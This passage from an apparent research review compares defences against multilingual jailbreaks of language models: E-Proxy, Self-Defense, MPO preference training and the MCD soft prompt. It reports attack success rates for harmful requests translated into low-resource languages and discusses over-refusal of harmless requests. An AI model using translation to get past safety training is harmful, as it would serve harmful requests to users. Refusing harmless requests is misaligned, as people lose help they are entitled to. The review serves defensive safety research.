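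DeepSeek doesn't show the same advantage. Its multilingual scores range from 29.5% to 31.6%, differences that could easily be chance. It was close to guessing before any training, so it had little multilingual ability to lose on this exam. Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation*, also found Llama3 unusually easy to damage. Fine-tuning on safe answers in several languages lowered its score on a similar multilingual exam from 48.17% to 17.65%, but lowered Qwen-3-8B's only from 64.65% to 59.22%. E-Proxy's benefit for general ability may therefore be large mainly on models like Llama3.

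Zhang, Guo and colleagues also trained models on requests in the target language with refusals in English. On Llama3, this lowered the multilingual score to 19.2%, more than fully translated data did. English therefore seems to protect Llama3's multilingual ability when used for the request, but not when used only for the refusal.

The model trained on translated safety data mixed with general data scored 10.1% on the multilingual exam, the strangest result. That is far below chance, even though the general data should have protected its general ability. The model must often have failed to choose a valid option, either because it refused or perhaps because the general data had taught it to write out answers in full. Zhang, Guo and colleagues credit both translated-data methods to Li and colleagues, whose own training set contained only questions that counted as malicious.

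The English prompt also differs from the one Wang and colleagues tested on ChatGPT. They asked for an answer in the user's language, whereas with this prompt, the model had to both think and answer in English. Answering in English was enough to prevent most harmful answers in the opening experiment, so the improvement is weak evidence that thinking in English helps. A Javanese speaker would also get every answer in English, which is why the table has no exam scores for this defence.

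### How the retest handled Self-Defense

Self-Defense did much worse in the retest than in its original test. Deng and colleagues had used it to cut ChatGPT's unsafe rate outside English by 61%, but in the retest it reduced average attack success by only 28% on Llama3 and about 50% on DeepSeek. But the two tests used quite different versions of the method.

In the original Self-Defense, the model wrote both harmful and ordinary requests, and 70% of the training pairs were ordinary. In the version Zhang, Guo and colleagues describe, the model writes a safe English response to a harmful request and then translates it. Their description doesn't mention ordinary pairs. According to the appendix, methods "involving general training" drew half of their data from Aya, a multilingual collection of instructions and answers, but the appendix doesn't list those methods or give a separate recipe for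 Self-Defense. If their version had no ordinary pairs, it lacked the data meant to protect general ability.

Self-Defense depends on the model's own translations, and the retest used Llama3-8B, which is probably a much weaker translator into Javanese or Swahili than ChatGPT was. The retest is therefore reasonable evidence that Self-Defense works poorly with small models, but weaker evidence about the method in general. Qin and colleagues also list a "Self-Defense" among their baselines, but they cite an unrelated method in which a model checks answers for harm, so their results don't test this one.

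It is also unclear when each training run stopped. According to the appendix, the researchers set a threshold of 5% attack success to make the methods comparable, then compared how much general ability each model retained. But Self-Defense is above 5% on both models in the table, while E-Proxy and translated data are far below it. Exam scores fell quickly during training on translated data, so stopping at 5% might have preserved more of Llama3's ability.

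### What the exam questions could miss

All 500 E-Proxy examples begin with "Please answer in" and the name of a language, and all end in a refusal. A model could fit this data by refusing every request that contains the instruction, whether or not the request is harmful. The exam would not detect this, because its questions don't contain the instruction.

The exam may also have favoured E-Proxy over translated data. A model trained on translated data sees Swahili requests paired only with refusals, so it can learn to refuse anything in Swahili. Zhang, Guo and colleagues attribute its falling scores to overfitting, with the model refusing regardless of the input. The exam questions are also in Swahili, so this habit would lower its score. An E-Proxy model never sees a Swahili request in training, so part of its higher score may come from its training examples looking less like the exam.

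Other research suggests this danger is real. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, removed the harmful parts of harmful training requests, leaving harmless requests with similar wording. A version of Llama3 without safety training refused 3.63% of these. After training on refusals alone, it refused all of them, along with 96.39% of paraphrases that left out many of the original details. Xue and colleagues argue that harmless phrases such as "Can you help me" come to trigger refusals when they appear repeatedly in harmful requests. The instruction about language in E-Proxy's data appears far more regularly than such phrases do.

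Exam scores are also a poor measure of over-refusal. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, trained Llama-3.1-8B on the same safety requests with different kinds of response, mixing in the same ordinary examples each time. The model trained with only standard refusals as safety responses answered 48% of the harmless but dangerous-sounding requests in XSTest, while the one trained with only explanations of the danger answered 71%. Yet their average scores on six general tests were nearly the same, at 53.9% and 53.3%. E-Proxy's safety responses are all standard refusals, with no explanation specific to the request.

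None of this shows that E-Proxy models over-refuse. They still answer exam questions in English and five other languages, but most exam questions look nothing like the commands in AdvBench. A better test of over-refusal would use ordinary requests for instructions, some in the target language and some in English with "Please answer in Swahili" in front. Zhang, Guo and colleagues don't report results for either kind of request.

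Xue and colleagues also suggest a likely remedy: training on harmless requests that share the suspect wording, paired with helpful answers. When 248 such examples replaced about 22,000 general ones, their Llama3 model's refusal rate on a set of school mathematics problems fell from 95.75% to 0.99%, but its attack success rate on one test of harmful requests rose from 1.36% to 7.95%. For E-Proxy, the matching examples would be harmless English requests that carry the same instruction, paired with helpful answers in Javanese or Swahili. Someone would have to write or translate those answers, so the data would take more work to produce.

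## Matching other languages to English in preference training

Self-Defense and E-Proxy both train a model on good answers alone. Preference training instead pairs a safe answer with an unsafe one for each request, and makes the safe one more likely relative to the other. A developer therefore needs twice as many answers in every language, half of them harmful. Qin and colleagues, who had GPT-4o write the answers for their experiments, put the cost at about $650 for safe answers alone and $1,200 for pairs.

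Preference pairs are scarce outside English, so developers often translate English ones, but preference training is sensitive to the errors that translation introduces. Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025), mainly from Harbin Institute of Technology with partners in Singapore and Australia, proposed a way around this problem in *MPO*. Their method, multilingual reward gap optimization (MPO), measures how strongly a model favours safe answers in English, then trains it to favour them as strongly in other languages.

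### Why noisy pairs mislead a model

The most widely used form of preference training is direct preference optimization (DPO), which compares the model in training with a frozen copy of the original. For a request *x* with a safe answer *s* and an unsafe answer *u*, the loss is

loss = −log σ( β log [π(*s*|*x*) / π₀(*s*|*x*)] − β log [π(*u*|*x*) / π₀(*u*|*x*)] )

Here π is the probability that the model in training gives to a whole answer, π₀ is the frozen copy's probability for the same answer, σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β sets the scale. The loss shrinks as the safe answer becomes more likely relative to the unsafe one, but it never reaches zero, so every pair keeps pushing the model to widen the gap.

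In a well-written English pair, the answers differ mainly in safety. After machine translation, they may also differ in fluency or translation errors, and DPO trains the model on those differences too. If the safe answer has turned into nonsense, the model learns to prefer nonsense. This could harm the results, since *CroCo* (2026), a study of preference training across languages, cites evidence that DPO's results depend mostly on the quality of the preferred answers.

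*RLHF Can Speak Many Languages* (2024) suggested that translation had undermined earlier work on general helpfulness. The Okapi models, trained on translated preferences, had performed worse than a model with no preference training. To address this, the 2024 study paired good answers written directly in each language with machine-translated ones, so that the model would learn to avoid the style of translations.

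In a safety-training experiment, Zhao and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B translate its own English preference pairs, then trained it on them using DPO with an added imitation term. The attack success rate on MultiJail fell from 14.60% to 1.90% in English, but rose from 49.52% to 80.00% in Bengali and from 37.78% to 81.27% in Swahili. An operator who tested only in English would have seen a clear improvement. Some of the rise in Bengali and Swahili may be incoherence, because Zhao and colleagues count irrelevant answers as successful attacks.

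### The reward gap

MPO relies on a simple measure of how far a model favours a safe answer over an unsafe one. With |*s*| and |*u*| as the lengths of the two answers in tokens, the reward gap is

gap = (1/|*s*|) log π(*s*|*x*) − (1/|*u*|) log π(*u*|*x*)

An answer's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, and each term in the reward gap divides that sum by the number of tokens to give an average. Suppose an English refusal has 20 tokens and a total log-probability of −10, or −0.5 per token, while the harmful answer to the same request has 60 tokens and a total of −120, or −2 per token. The reward gap is −0.5 − (−2) = 1.5, so the refusal's average token is about 4.5 times as likely as the harmful answer's.

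Suppose the Swahili refusal has 30 tokens and a total log-probability of −60, and the harmful Swahili answer has 80 tokens and a total of −164. The averages per token are −2 and −2.05, so the gap is 0.05 and the model barely distinguishes the two. Without averaging, the gaps would look nearly the same in both languages, at 110 in English and 104 in Swahili. This is because harmful answers tend to be longer than refusals, and their length alone lowers their total probability.

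Zhao and colleagues measured the gap in three open models on 100 requests in each of six languages and compared it with the attack success rate on the same requests.

| Model | Measure | English | Chinese | Arabic | Korean | Bengali | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Reward gap | 1.58 | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.29 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Attack success (%) | 9 | 22 | 15 | 50 | 55 | 57 |
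| Gemma-2-9B | Reward gap | 2.32 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.41 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Attack success (%) | 0 | 9 | 4 | 14 | 24 | 26 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Reward gap | 1.87 | 1.81 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Attack success (%) | 13 | 9 | 20 | 21 | 69 | 98 |

Within each model, languages with larger gaps generally have lower attack success rates, but the match is loose. Llama's gaps in Chinese and Korean are similar, yet attacks succeed more than twice as often in Korean. The pattern doesn't appear with DPO's own measure, which compares the model with its base version and doesn't average over length. By that measure, Llama's preference for safe answers is stronger in Bengali than in English.

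The English gap may also be inflated. In the training data, and probably in this comparison, the model wrote the English refusal itself, while the refusals in other languages are machine translations of it. A model tends to give its own wording a high probability, so some of the difference between English and Swahili may have little to do with safety.

### The two loss terms

MPO's training loss is the sum of two terms. One pulls the gap in the target language, gap*ₜ*, towards the English gap for the same request:

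*L*₁ = average of (β · gap*ₜ* − gap*ₑ*)²

The frozen original model supplies the English value, gap*ₑ*, so it stays constant during training. Each update changes the model in proportion to β · gap*ₜ* − gap*ₑ*. In the invented example, with β = 1, the difference is 0.05 − 1.5 = −1.45. This produces a strong push to make the Swahili refusal more likely, the harmful answer less likely, or both. At a gap of 1.4, the push is about a fifteenth as strong, and at 1.5 it stops. (Zhao and colleagues write in an appendix that the update preserves or enlarges a gap above the target, but the squared loss would reduce it.)

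The constant β also changes the target, because *L*₁ reaches zero when gap*ₜ* equals gap*ₑ*/β. Zhao and colleagues used β = 1 for Llama and 1.5 for Gemma and Qwen, so the target for the latter two is two-thirds of the English gap.

MPO still trains on the translated answers, so bad translations can still harm it. But a garbled pair stops changing the model once its gap reaches the target, whereas DPO would keep widening the gap. This is probably one reason poor translations harm MPO less than DPO.

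The other term holds English in place:

*L*₂ = average of ‖*h* − *h*₀‖²

*h* is the list of numbers that represents an English request inside the model at the request's last token, and *h*₀ is the same list in the original model. All languages share the model's weights, so an update meant for Swahili can also affect English. *L*₂ is zero when the English representations are unchanged and grows with the square of any shift, so training favours updates that shift them less. *L*₂ doesn't directly constrain the English answers.

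### Results on Llama and Gemma

The training data came from 100 harmful English requests in PKU-SafeRLHF, a collection of paired answers. Zhao and colleagues had each model write its own refusals and paired them with the collection's unsafe answers. They used Google Translate to translate the pairs into Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Arabic, Bengali and Swahili, for a total of 700 pairs including the English originals. They trained every method in the comparison on the same pairs and tuned each one's settings separately.

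The table gives attack success rates in percent. The MultiJail averages cover English, Chinese, Korean, Arabic, Bengali and Swahili. AdvBench-X, a translated version of AdvBench, adds Japanese. ORPO is a variant of preference training that needs no frozen copy of the model.

| Training | Llama, English | Llama, Bengali | Llama, Swahili | Llama, MultiJail average | Llama, AdvBench-X average | Gemma, MultiJail average |
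|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.60 | 49.52 | 37.78 | 31.91 | 20.86 | 10.95 |
| Safe answers only | 12.70 | 31.75 | 39.37 | 22.28 | 8.31 | 10.11 |
| DPO | 6.35 | 22.86 | 37.14 | 14.65 | 5.40 | 10.64 |
| ORPO | 9.52 | 18.73 | 21.27 | 11.48 | 3.51 | 8.78 |
| MPO | 2.22 | 12.38 | 10.79 | 5.98 | 2.27 | 6.77 |

On Llama, DPO halved the average but left the Swahili rate almost unchanged, while MPO cut it by more than two-thirds. rDPO, a variant of DPO designed for noisy data, did not help, averaging 33.34%. Gemma was safer to begin with and improved less. Its Bengali rate fell only from 20.32% to 16.51%. MPO also did best on requests that mix languages. The MultiJail and AdvBench-X averages cover only languages that were also in the training data, so they don't show how well the method would work in a new language.

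Zhao and colleagues used three sizes of the NLLB translation model, from 600 million to 3.3 billion parameters, to produce the data. MPO did best with each version, while the other methods' results varied considerably. On the pairs that Llama had translated itself, MPO brought the average down to 5.61%, compared with 34.45% for DPO with the imitation term. Adding more pairs brought diminishing returns for every method and eventually made some methods other than MPO worse.

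### How much of the effect comes from English

Zhao and colleagues replaced the English gap with other targets to test whether English mattered. The table gives the average attack success against Llama on MultiJail and Llama's average score on MT-Bench, in which GPT-4o marks answers to open-ended questions from 1 to 10.

| Target for the gap | Attack success (%) | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 31.91 | 5.17 |
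| English gap for each request (MPO) | 5.98 | 5.25 |
| Arabic gap | 16.99 | – |
| Swahili gap | 44.50 | – |
| Bengali gap | 58.20 | – |
| Fixed at 0.1 | 56.91 | 4.82 |
| Fixed at 0.5 | 21.17 | 5.09 |
| Fixed at 1.0 | 7.20 | 4.99 |
| Fixed at 1.58 | 5.13 | 5.17 |
| Fixed at 2.0 | 2.12 | 4.47 |
| Fixed at 10 | 2.43 | 4.16 |

Aligning the other languages with Bengali nearly doubled the attack success rate. Zhao and colleagues take this as evidence that the dominant language gives a more reliable signal. A simpler explanation is that Llama's gap in Bengali is tiny, so using it as the target trains the model to reduce its preference for safe answers wherever that preference is stronger. A fixed target of 0.1 did almost the same damage. Arabic also fits this explanation, since its average gap in the earlier measurement was 0.60 and its result falls between those for fixed targets of 0.5 and 1.0.

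The results with fixed targets also cast doubt on whether each request needs its own English value. Targets of 2.0 or more made the model safer still but damaged its general ability, with the Arabic MT-Bench score dropping from 5.43 to 3.43 at 2.0. But a target of 1.58, the average English gap in the training data, worked about as well as MPO, with both the attack success rate and the MT-Bench score slightly lower. Zhao and colleagues describe the gains from this setting as limited, which is hard to reconcile with their own figures. English seems useful mainly as a guide to how large the target should be.

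The English value has to stay fixed. When Zhao and colleagues recalculated it from the model in training, Llama's average attack success rate rose to about 65%. The loss depends only on the difference between the two gaps, so a model can reduce the loss by weakening its preference for safe answers in English.

Without averaging over length, the attack success rate was 45.13%, higher than with no training. Without *L*₂, the rate was 4.87%, slightly lower than with full MPO, but the MT-Bench score fell to 4.86, with the largest loss in Japanese. Replacing *L*₂ with the constraint that many preference methods use, which keeps the model's word probabilities close to the original's, restricted the model too much. The MT-Bench score stayed at 5.32, but the attack success rate rose to 42.06%.

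### General ability and over-refusal

MPO changed most ability scores very little. Llama's MT-Bench score went from 7.31 to 7.25 in English and from 4.81 to 4.92 on average in the six other languages. Its score on multiple-choice exam questions went from 67.7% to 67.1% in English and from 45.4% to 44.7% in the others. Gemma's scores on both tests were nearly unchanged.

After MPO training, scores on school mathematics problems in languages other than English rose from 40.1% to 44.7% for Llama and from 72.9% to 74.8% for Gemma. Most of Llama's gain came in Swahili, where ordinary training on safe answers helped just as much, so that gain can't be attributed to MPO's loss terms. For Gemma, however, training on safe answers cut the Bengali score from 66.0% to 43.6%, while MPO raised it to 70.0% and DPO to 67.6%.

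Zhao and colleagues report no test of over-refusal in the main text or appendices. All 700 training pairs reward a refusal, and none of the ability tests consists of harmless requests that sound dangerous. MPO is supposed to bring other languages up to the English standard, but it also reduced Llama's attack success rate in English from 14.60% to 2.22%. The rates in Chinese, Korean and Arabic ended below the original English rate. The training evidently made Llama more inclined to refuse in general, but without tests on harmless requests, it is unclear whether Llama became better at recognising harm or only more cautious.

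Miao, Qiu and colleagues (2026) later compared MPO and other methods with their own in *Who Bridges Safety?*, but they tested only their own for over-refusal, so the comparison doesn't show whether MPO causes it. Their MPO figures for each language also match the original ones to the second decimal place, so they aren't an independent test of MPO's safety.

### Chinese as the anchor for Qwen2.5

Qwen2.5 is strong in both English and Chinese, so Zhao and colleagues tried each as the anchor, the language whose gap the other languages are trained to match. With Chinese as the anchor, average attack success on MultiJail fell from 37.62% to 30.32%. With English, it fell only to 35.61%, a slightly worse result than ordinary training on safe answers produced.

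The reward gap would not have predicted this, since it was slightly larger in English. The attack success rate was a better predictor. Before training, Qwen2.5 gave harmful or irrelevant answers to 13 of the 100 English requests and 9 of the Chinese ones. A developer choosing an anchor should probably test both languages directly.

Even with the better anchor, the attack success rate in Swahili fell only from 98.10% to 92.38%. Qwen2.5 scores 2.37 out of 10 on MT-Bench in Swahili and often gives answers unrelated to the question, which count here as successful attacks. Incoherent answers probably make up much of that 92%, and safety training can't fix them.

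### A separate test and larger models

Qin and colleagues ran MPO again under different conditions. They took their training requests from XSafety and had GPT-4o write both answers to each directly in English, Chinese, Arabic or Bengali. They tested four models on all ten languages of MultiJail, six of which were not in the training data. As in the original study, irrelevant answers counted as successful attacks. The exam scores are averages over 15 languages.

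| Model | Attack success, no training (%) | DPO | MPO | Exam, no training (%) | DPO | MPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20.26 | 14.13 | 14.86 | 58.26 | 58.04 | 58.17 |
| Qwen3-8B | 21.68 | 19.53 | 12.44 | 64.65 | 65.15 | 64.78 |
| Llama-2-7B | 22.03 | 18.70 | 19.68 | 32.05 | 31.86 | 31.91 |
| Llama-3-8B | 21.21 | 8.44 | 11.84 | 48.17 | 41.53 | 47.87 |

MPO reduced attack success on every model, but clearly beat DPO on only one of the four. On a second test set, drawn from PKU-SafeRLHF, it beat DPO on three. Its advantage over DPO in preserving the models' abilities was more consistent. With rDPO, Llama-3's attack success rate was 6.09%, lower than with MPO or DPO, but its exam score fell to 22.86%, below chance.

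The results are uneven across languages. In Swahili, which was not in the training data, MPO cut Llama-3's rate from 69.52% to 14.92%, while DPO only cut it to 53.33%. In Bengali, which was in the data, MPO raised the rate from 13.97% to 22.22%, and in English from 2.54% to 5.40%. One possible reason is that GPT-4o wrote the safe answers. In the original experiment they were the model's own refusals, so the English gap measured its existing behaviour. The gap may be a poorer target when the wording is GPT-4o's.

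MPO was also more sensitive to the source of the data than the original experiments suggested. When Qin and colleagues had a smaller model, Qwen3-32B, write the answers instead of GPT-4o, Qwen3-8B's attack success rate after MPO rose from 9.08% to 13.04% on the PKU-SafeRLHF requests. The rate after DPO rose less, from 18.90% to 21.28%, but was still well above MPO's.

Nobody in these studies tested MPO on a large model. The three main models in the original experiments have 7 to 9 billion parameters, which Zhao and colleagues name as a limitation. They report in an appendix that MPO also improved Aya-101, a model built for many languages, in all seven languages tested.

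Plain DPO may be good enough for larger models, at least in better-resourced languages. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) used it to train models on machine-written refusal data in 12 European languages. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model stayed safe and kept answering in the right language, with little loss of performance. Smaller models struggled, especially in low-resource settings. Training only on English pairs was not enough to make models safe in the other languages, even for the same kinds of harm.

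## A learned safety prompt trained on several languages at once

E-Proxy and MPO change the chatbot's weights. In *Multilingual Collaborative Defense for Large Language Models* (2025), Li, Xu and colleagues at Beijing Jiaotong University left the weights frozen and trained only the safety prompt, the standing instruction an operator places before every request. Their method, MCD, starts from an ordinary English safety prompt and adjusts it using the same questions in English, Danish, Korean, Greek and Irish.

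### A prompt made of numbers

A language model looks up each token of its input in a fixed table to get a list of numbers called an embedding. A prompt written in words can use only the embeddings in that table. A soft prompt is a series of embeddings that need not match any token, so training can adjust every number in it in small steps.

Anyone can type the instruction to think in English, but Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Safety Operator* that a soft prompt can't be read as text or sent through a text-only interface. Whoever deploys a soft prompt has to run the model themselves, and one trained for one model generally won't work with another.

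MCD extends an English-only method called Directed Representation Optimization (DRO). Zheng, Yin and colleagues at Tsinghua University, the University of California, Los Angeles, and Tencent introduced DRO in *On Prompt-Driven Safeguarding for Large Language Models* (2024). They examined eight open models and found that the models' internal states already separated harmful from harmless questions without a safety prompt. Adding a safety prompt did little to sharpen this separation but pushed both kinds of question towards refusal, so the models also refused some harmless ones. DRO therefore trains the safety prompt to push harmful questions towards refusal and harmless ones away from it.

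The trained prompts stay close to the original wording. When Zheng and colleagues replaced each list of numbers with the nearest token, 18 of 24 prompts matched their original text, and the other six differed only slightly.

### Rotating the central language

The training questions come from DRO. They are 100 pairs of English "how to" questions, one harmful and one harmless, built around the same verb. In one pair, the harmful question is about constructing a false story and the harmless one about constructing a bridge. Because the verb is the same, the prompt can't lower its loss just by reacting to it. Li, Xu and colleagues translated the questions into the other four languages and trained the prompt as follows:

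1. One language becomes the centre.
2. The program takes a batch of questions in that language and the same questions in the other four.
3. The model reads each question after the current soft prompt, and the program records the model's internal state at the question's last token.
4. The program calculates four losses and adjusts the soft prompt to reduce their weighted sum.
5. After a set number of steps, the next language becomes the centre, until each has had a turn.

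The final adjustments all come from the last language in the rotation, which could favour that language. Li, Xu and colleagues don't report trying a different order.

### The four losses

Before training starts, the program fits two simple classifiers to the model's internal states. One scores how likely the model is to refuse a question, and the other how harmful the question is. Let *r* be a question's refusal score with the soft prompt, and *r*₀ its score with the original written prompt. With *y* = 1 for a harmful question and 0 for a harmless one, the refusal loss is

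*L*ᵣ = −*y* log σ(*r* − *r*₀) − (1 − *y*) log(1 − σ(*r* − *r*₀))

where σ again maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If the soft prompt raises a question's score by 2, the loss is 0.13 for a harmful question and 2.13 for a harmless one. The harmfulness loss, *L*ₕ, has the same form but uses the harmfulness score.

The consistency loss is what MCD adds to DRO. For a question in *n* languages, with *xᵢ* as the internal state in language *i*, it is

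*L*ₘ = Σᵢ *d*( *xᵢ*, (1/(*n* − 1)) Σⱼ *xⱼ* )

where *j* runs over every language except *i*, and *d* is a distance that Li, Xu and colleagues don't define. The loss shrinks as each language's state approaches the average of the others. It addresses the weak link to English refusal that *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* later documented.

MPO holds English fixed and pulls other languages towards it, but *L*ₘ has no fixed anchor, so moving the English state towards the Irish one would reduce *L*ₘ just as well as moving the Irish state towards the English one. Only the refusal and harmfulness losses push the languages towards the same safe behaviour.

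The remaining loss is a form of regularisation, which limits unwanted changes:

*L*ᵤ = ‖*U*ᵀ(*x* − *x*₀)‖² / *N*

Here *x* and *x*₀ are the internal states with the soft and written prompts, and *N* is the number of dimensions in each. *U* selects the dimensions that the two classifiers don't use, so the loss discourages changes unrelated to harm or refusal. The full objective is *L*ᵣ + *L*ₕ + 0.001*L*ₘ + 0.001*L*ᵤ.

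A much larger weight on *L*ₘ could cause trouble, because the state at the last token also determines how the answer begins. If that state were identical in all five languages, every answer would start with the same word. Li, Xu and colleagues don't report how often the models answered in the user's language, though they include sample answers in Danish, Greek, Irish and Korean.

### Results by language

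They tested MCD mainly on openchat-3.5, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B, three open models with about 7 billion parameters each. They took harmful requests from MaliciousInstruct, a set of 100 questions, and the first 100 commands in AdvBench, and translated both sets with Google Translate. The table gives the number of successful attacks per 100 requests with the original written prompt and with MCD. Each average is the mean of the five counts in its row.

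| Model | Test | Prompt | English | Danish | Korean | Greek | Irish | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| openchat | MaliciousInstruct | Written | 7 | 23 | 41 | 25 | 45 | 28.2 |
| openchat | MaliciousInstruct | MCD | 3 | 2 | 3 | 8 | 4 | 4.0 |
| openchat | AdvBench | Written | 6 | 16 | 20 | 46 | 54 | 28.4 |
| openchat | AdvBench | MCD | 2 | 4 | 3 | 33 | 15 | 11.4 |
| Mistral | MaliciousInstruct | Written | 48 | 39 | 47 | 34 | 26 | 38.8 |
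| Mistral | MaliciousInstruct | MCD | 1 | 6 | 8 | 8 | 3 | 5.2 |
| Mistral | AdvBench | Written | 69 | 66 | 70 | 65 | 27 | 59.4 |
| Mistral | AdvBench | MCD | 10 | 14 | 7 | 21 | 7 | 11.8 |
| Qwen2.5 | MaliciousInstruct | Written | 22 | 26 | 13 | 19 | 35 | 23.0 |
| Qwen2.5 | MaliciousInstruct | MCD | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 2.0 |
| Qwen2.5 | AdvBench | Written | 2 | 12 | 3 | 18 | 56 | 18.2 |
| Qwen2.5 | AdvBench | MCD | 2 | 6 | 2 | 6 | 14 | 6.0 |

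On openchat, much of the gap between languages came from the written safety prompt. Without a prompt, attacks from MaliciousInstruct succeeded 63 times in English and 41 times in Irish. The written prompt cut the English count to 7, but the Irish count rose to 45. DRO, trained only in English, cut the English count further to 4, while the Irish count rose to 50 and the Greek from 25 to 35. With MCD, the English and Irish counts were nearly equal.

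Greek remained a weak point for openchat on AdvBench, with 33 successful attacks. A simpler version of the training, which split the 100 question pairs among the five languages and omitted the consistency loss, did slightly better, with 29. MaliciousInstruct may be the easier test for MCD because its questions resemble the "how to" questions in the training data, whereas AdvBench consists of commands.

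For Qwen2.5, the written prompt is a poor baseline on MaliciousInstruct because it did worse than no prompt, raising the average from 17.4 to 23.0 and the English count from 8 to 22. MCD still did much better than no prompt.

Several of the paper's summary figures don't match its counts. The main table gives openchat's MCD average on MaliciousInstruct as 7.6, but the five counts average 4.0, which is also the figure in a later table. The variance across languages is listed as 18.64, but the counts give 4.4. The 7.6 and 18.64 may both come from a different run. Even an average of 7.6 would be far below the written prompt's 28.2. The text also cites a variance of 27.76 on AdvBench while discussing openchat, but that is Mistral's figure. Openchat's is 138.64, mainly because of Greek.

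The judge model, Meta's Llama Guard 2, is a larger source of uncertainty. When Li, Xu and colleagues compared its verdicts with the data sets' own labels, it recognised 89% of the harmful items in MaliciousInstruct in English, but only 63% in Danish and 66% in Greek. If it missed harmful answers at the same rate, the true Danish and Greek counts on that test would be about one and a half times the reported ones. The researchers didn't check it in Korean or Irish. Its errors probably affect the comparison between prompts less than the counts, because the same judge assessed the answers produced with each prompt.

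An answer can also count as harmless because the model misinterpreted the request. In one example, the user asked in Irish how to harass someone by phone. With MCD, openchat apparently treated the user as the victim and gave advice on staying safe.

### Smaller and larger models

On the smaller Qwen2.5-3B, MCD cut the MaliciousInstruct average from 44.4 to 9.8, but 26 of 100 attacks still succeeded in English, compared with 3 in Irish. Llama3-8B was already fairly safe with the written prompt, averaging 2.2 on MaliciousInstruct and 4.0 on AdvBench. MCD reduced these averages to 0.6 and 1.2.

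A larger model might still need such a defence. With the written prompt, at most 6 attacks per 100 succeeded against Qwen2.5-14B in the other four languages, but in Irish 32 per 100 succeeded on MaliciousInstruct and 64 per 100 on AdvBench. Li, Xu and colleagues cite 14B models as evidence that MCD scales, but they report no MCD result for Qwen2.5-14B. In an earlier version of the paper, but not the final one, they warned that MCD might be hard to apply to models with strong safeguards and could make them worse.

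### How much the consistency loss adds

On openchat, removing the consistency loss raised the average number of successful attacks on MaliciousInstruct from 4.0 to 15.6. English hardly changed, going from 3 to 2, but Korean rose from 3 to 15, Greek from 8 to 21 and Irish from 4 to 33. The version without the loss still used all the questions in all five languages, so translated data alone did not give the weaker languages the same protection.

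The comparison may also include the effect of rotation. The results without the consistency loss are identical to those of a baseline that applied DRO's ordinary training to the translated questions, apparently without rotating the centre. Li, Xu and colleagues don't report a test of either the consistency loss or rotation without the other.

The evidence for the other losses is weaker. Openchat's average was 6.4 without the harmfulness loss and 7.8 without the refusal loss. Both look worse than 4.0, but if the 7.6 in the main table was a real result from another run, these differences could be noise. Removing regularisation left openchat's average at 4.0 but raised Qwen2.5's from 2.0 to 6.4, mostly because Danish went from 2 to 15. Without the consistency loss, Qwen2.5's average was 7.6.

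### Italian and Arabic

Li, Xu and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B on four languages from MultiJail to see whether the prompt worked in languages it had not been trained on. The table gives the number of successful attacks out of 315.

| Prompt | English | Korean | Italian | Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29 | 32 | 36 | 26 |
| Written | 37 | 31 | 32 | 28 |
| DRO, English only | 33 | 29 | 38 | 38 |
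| MCD | 14 | 7 | 16 | 14 |

Compared with the written prompt, MCD halved successful attacks in Italian and Arabic, two languages it had not been trained on. The reduction was larger in Korean, which was in the training data. (The text gives Korean's attack success rate as 6.35%, but 7 out of 315 is 2.2%.)

Neither Italian nor Arabic is a low-resource language. Li, Xu and colleagues report no MCD results for MultiJail's Bengali, Swahili or Javanese requests, and say they left out extremely low-resource languages because they had no reliable way to evaluate them.

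### Usefulness and refusals of harmless requests

AlpacaEval tests chatbots on ordinary requests, using a judge model to compare their answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo. Mistral's win rate, adjusted for answer length, fell from 29.55% with no safety prompt to 25.21% with MCD, a relative loss of about 15%. With DRO it was 24.31%, so the multilingual training did not add to the loss. AlpacaEval is in English, so it doesn't measure whether MCD made the model less useful in Danish, Korean, Greek or Irish.

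Li, Xu and colleagues state in the abstract that MCD reduces false refusals, but the main text and appendices give no refusal rates on harmless requests for any model in any language. The AlpacaEval score rules out refusal of most ordinary English requests, but it is weak evidence about harmless requests that sound dangerous.

The training design offers some indirect support, since half the questions are harmless and the refusal loss penalises moving them towards refusal. Zheng and colleagues tested DRO on 100 new harmless questions and found that the refusal rate across their eight models fell from 7.1% with the written prompt to 2.0% with the trained one. Dherin and colleagues later retested DRO on Google's small Gemma 3 1B model and found that the harmless questions were essential. The model refused 19.59% of harmless requests with a written safety instruction, but 61.53% after DRO training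 without the loss term for harmless questions.

MCD keeps that term, but these DRO results are for English and were obtained without the consistency loss, which also changes how the model processes harmless questions. The results make the claim about false refusals plausible for English but don't establish it for the other languages.

### Other kinds of jailbreak

Li, Xu and colleagues designed MCD for openly harmful requests. They acknowledge that a safety prompt alone is ineffective against other kinds of jailbreak, and they leave requests that disguise their purpose to future work.

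Zheng and colleagues had a more encouraging result with DRO on one such attack, which appends a computer-generated string to an English request. The attack's average success rate across their models was 54.1% without a safety prompt, 13.3% with the written prompt and 3.1% with the trained one. But the strings were optimised on Llama-2-chat and reused on the other models, so the test doesn't show how DRO would fare against an attacker who optimised them against the trained prompt.

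## Transfer from English without translated answers

MCD trains on translated questions without translated answers, but it changes only the prompt. Two methods from 2026 also need no translated answers, and they change the model's weights. Multilingual Self-Distillation (MSD), developed by Qin and colleagues at Tongji University and Shanghai AI Laboratory, uses the model's own response to an English request in place of a written answer. The other method trains only on English answers and pushes the model to represent the same request similarly in every language.

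### One model as teacher and student

In distillation, a student model learns to reproduce the output of a teacher, usually a larger model. The student can learn to match the probabilities the teacher assigns to every possible next token, which carry more information than the teacher's finished text. In self-distillation, the same model is both teacher and student, and the teacher does better only because its prompt contains more information.

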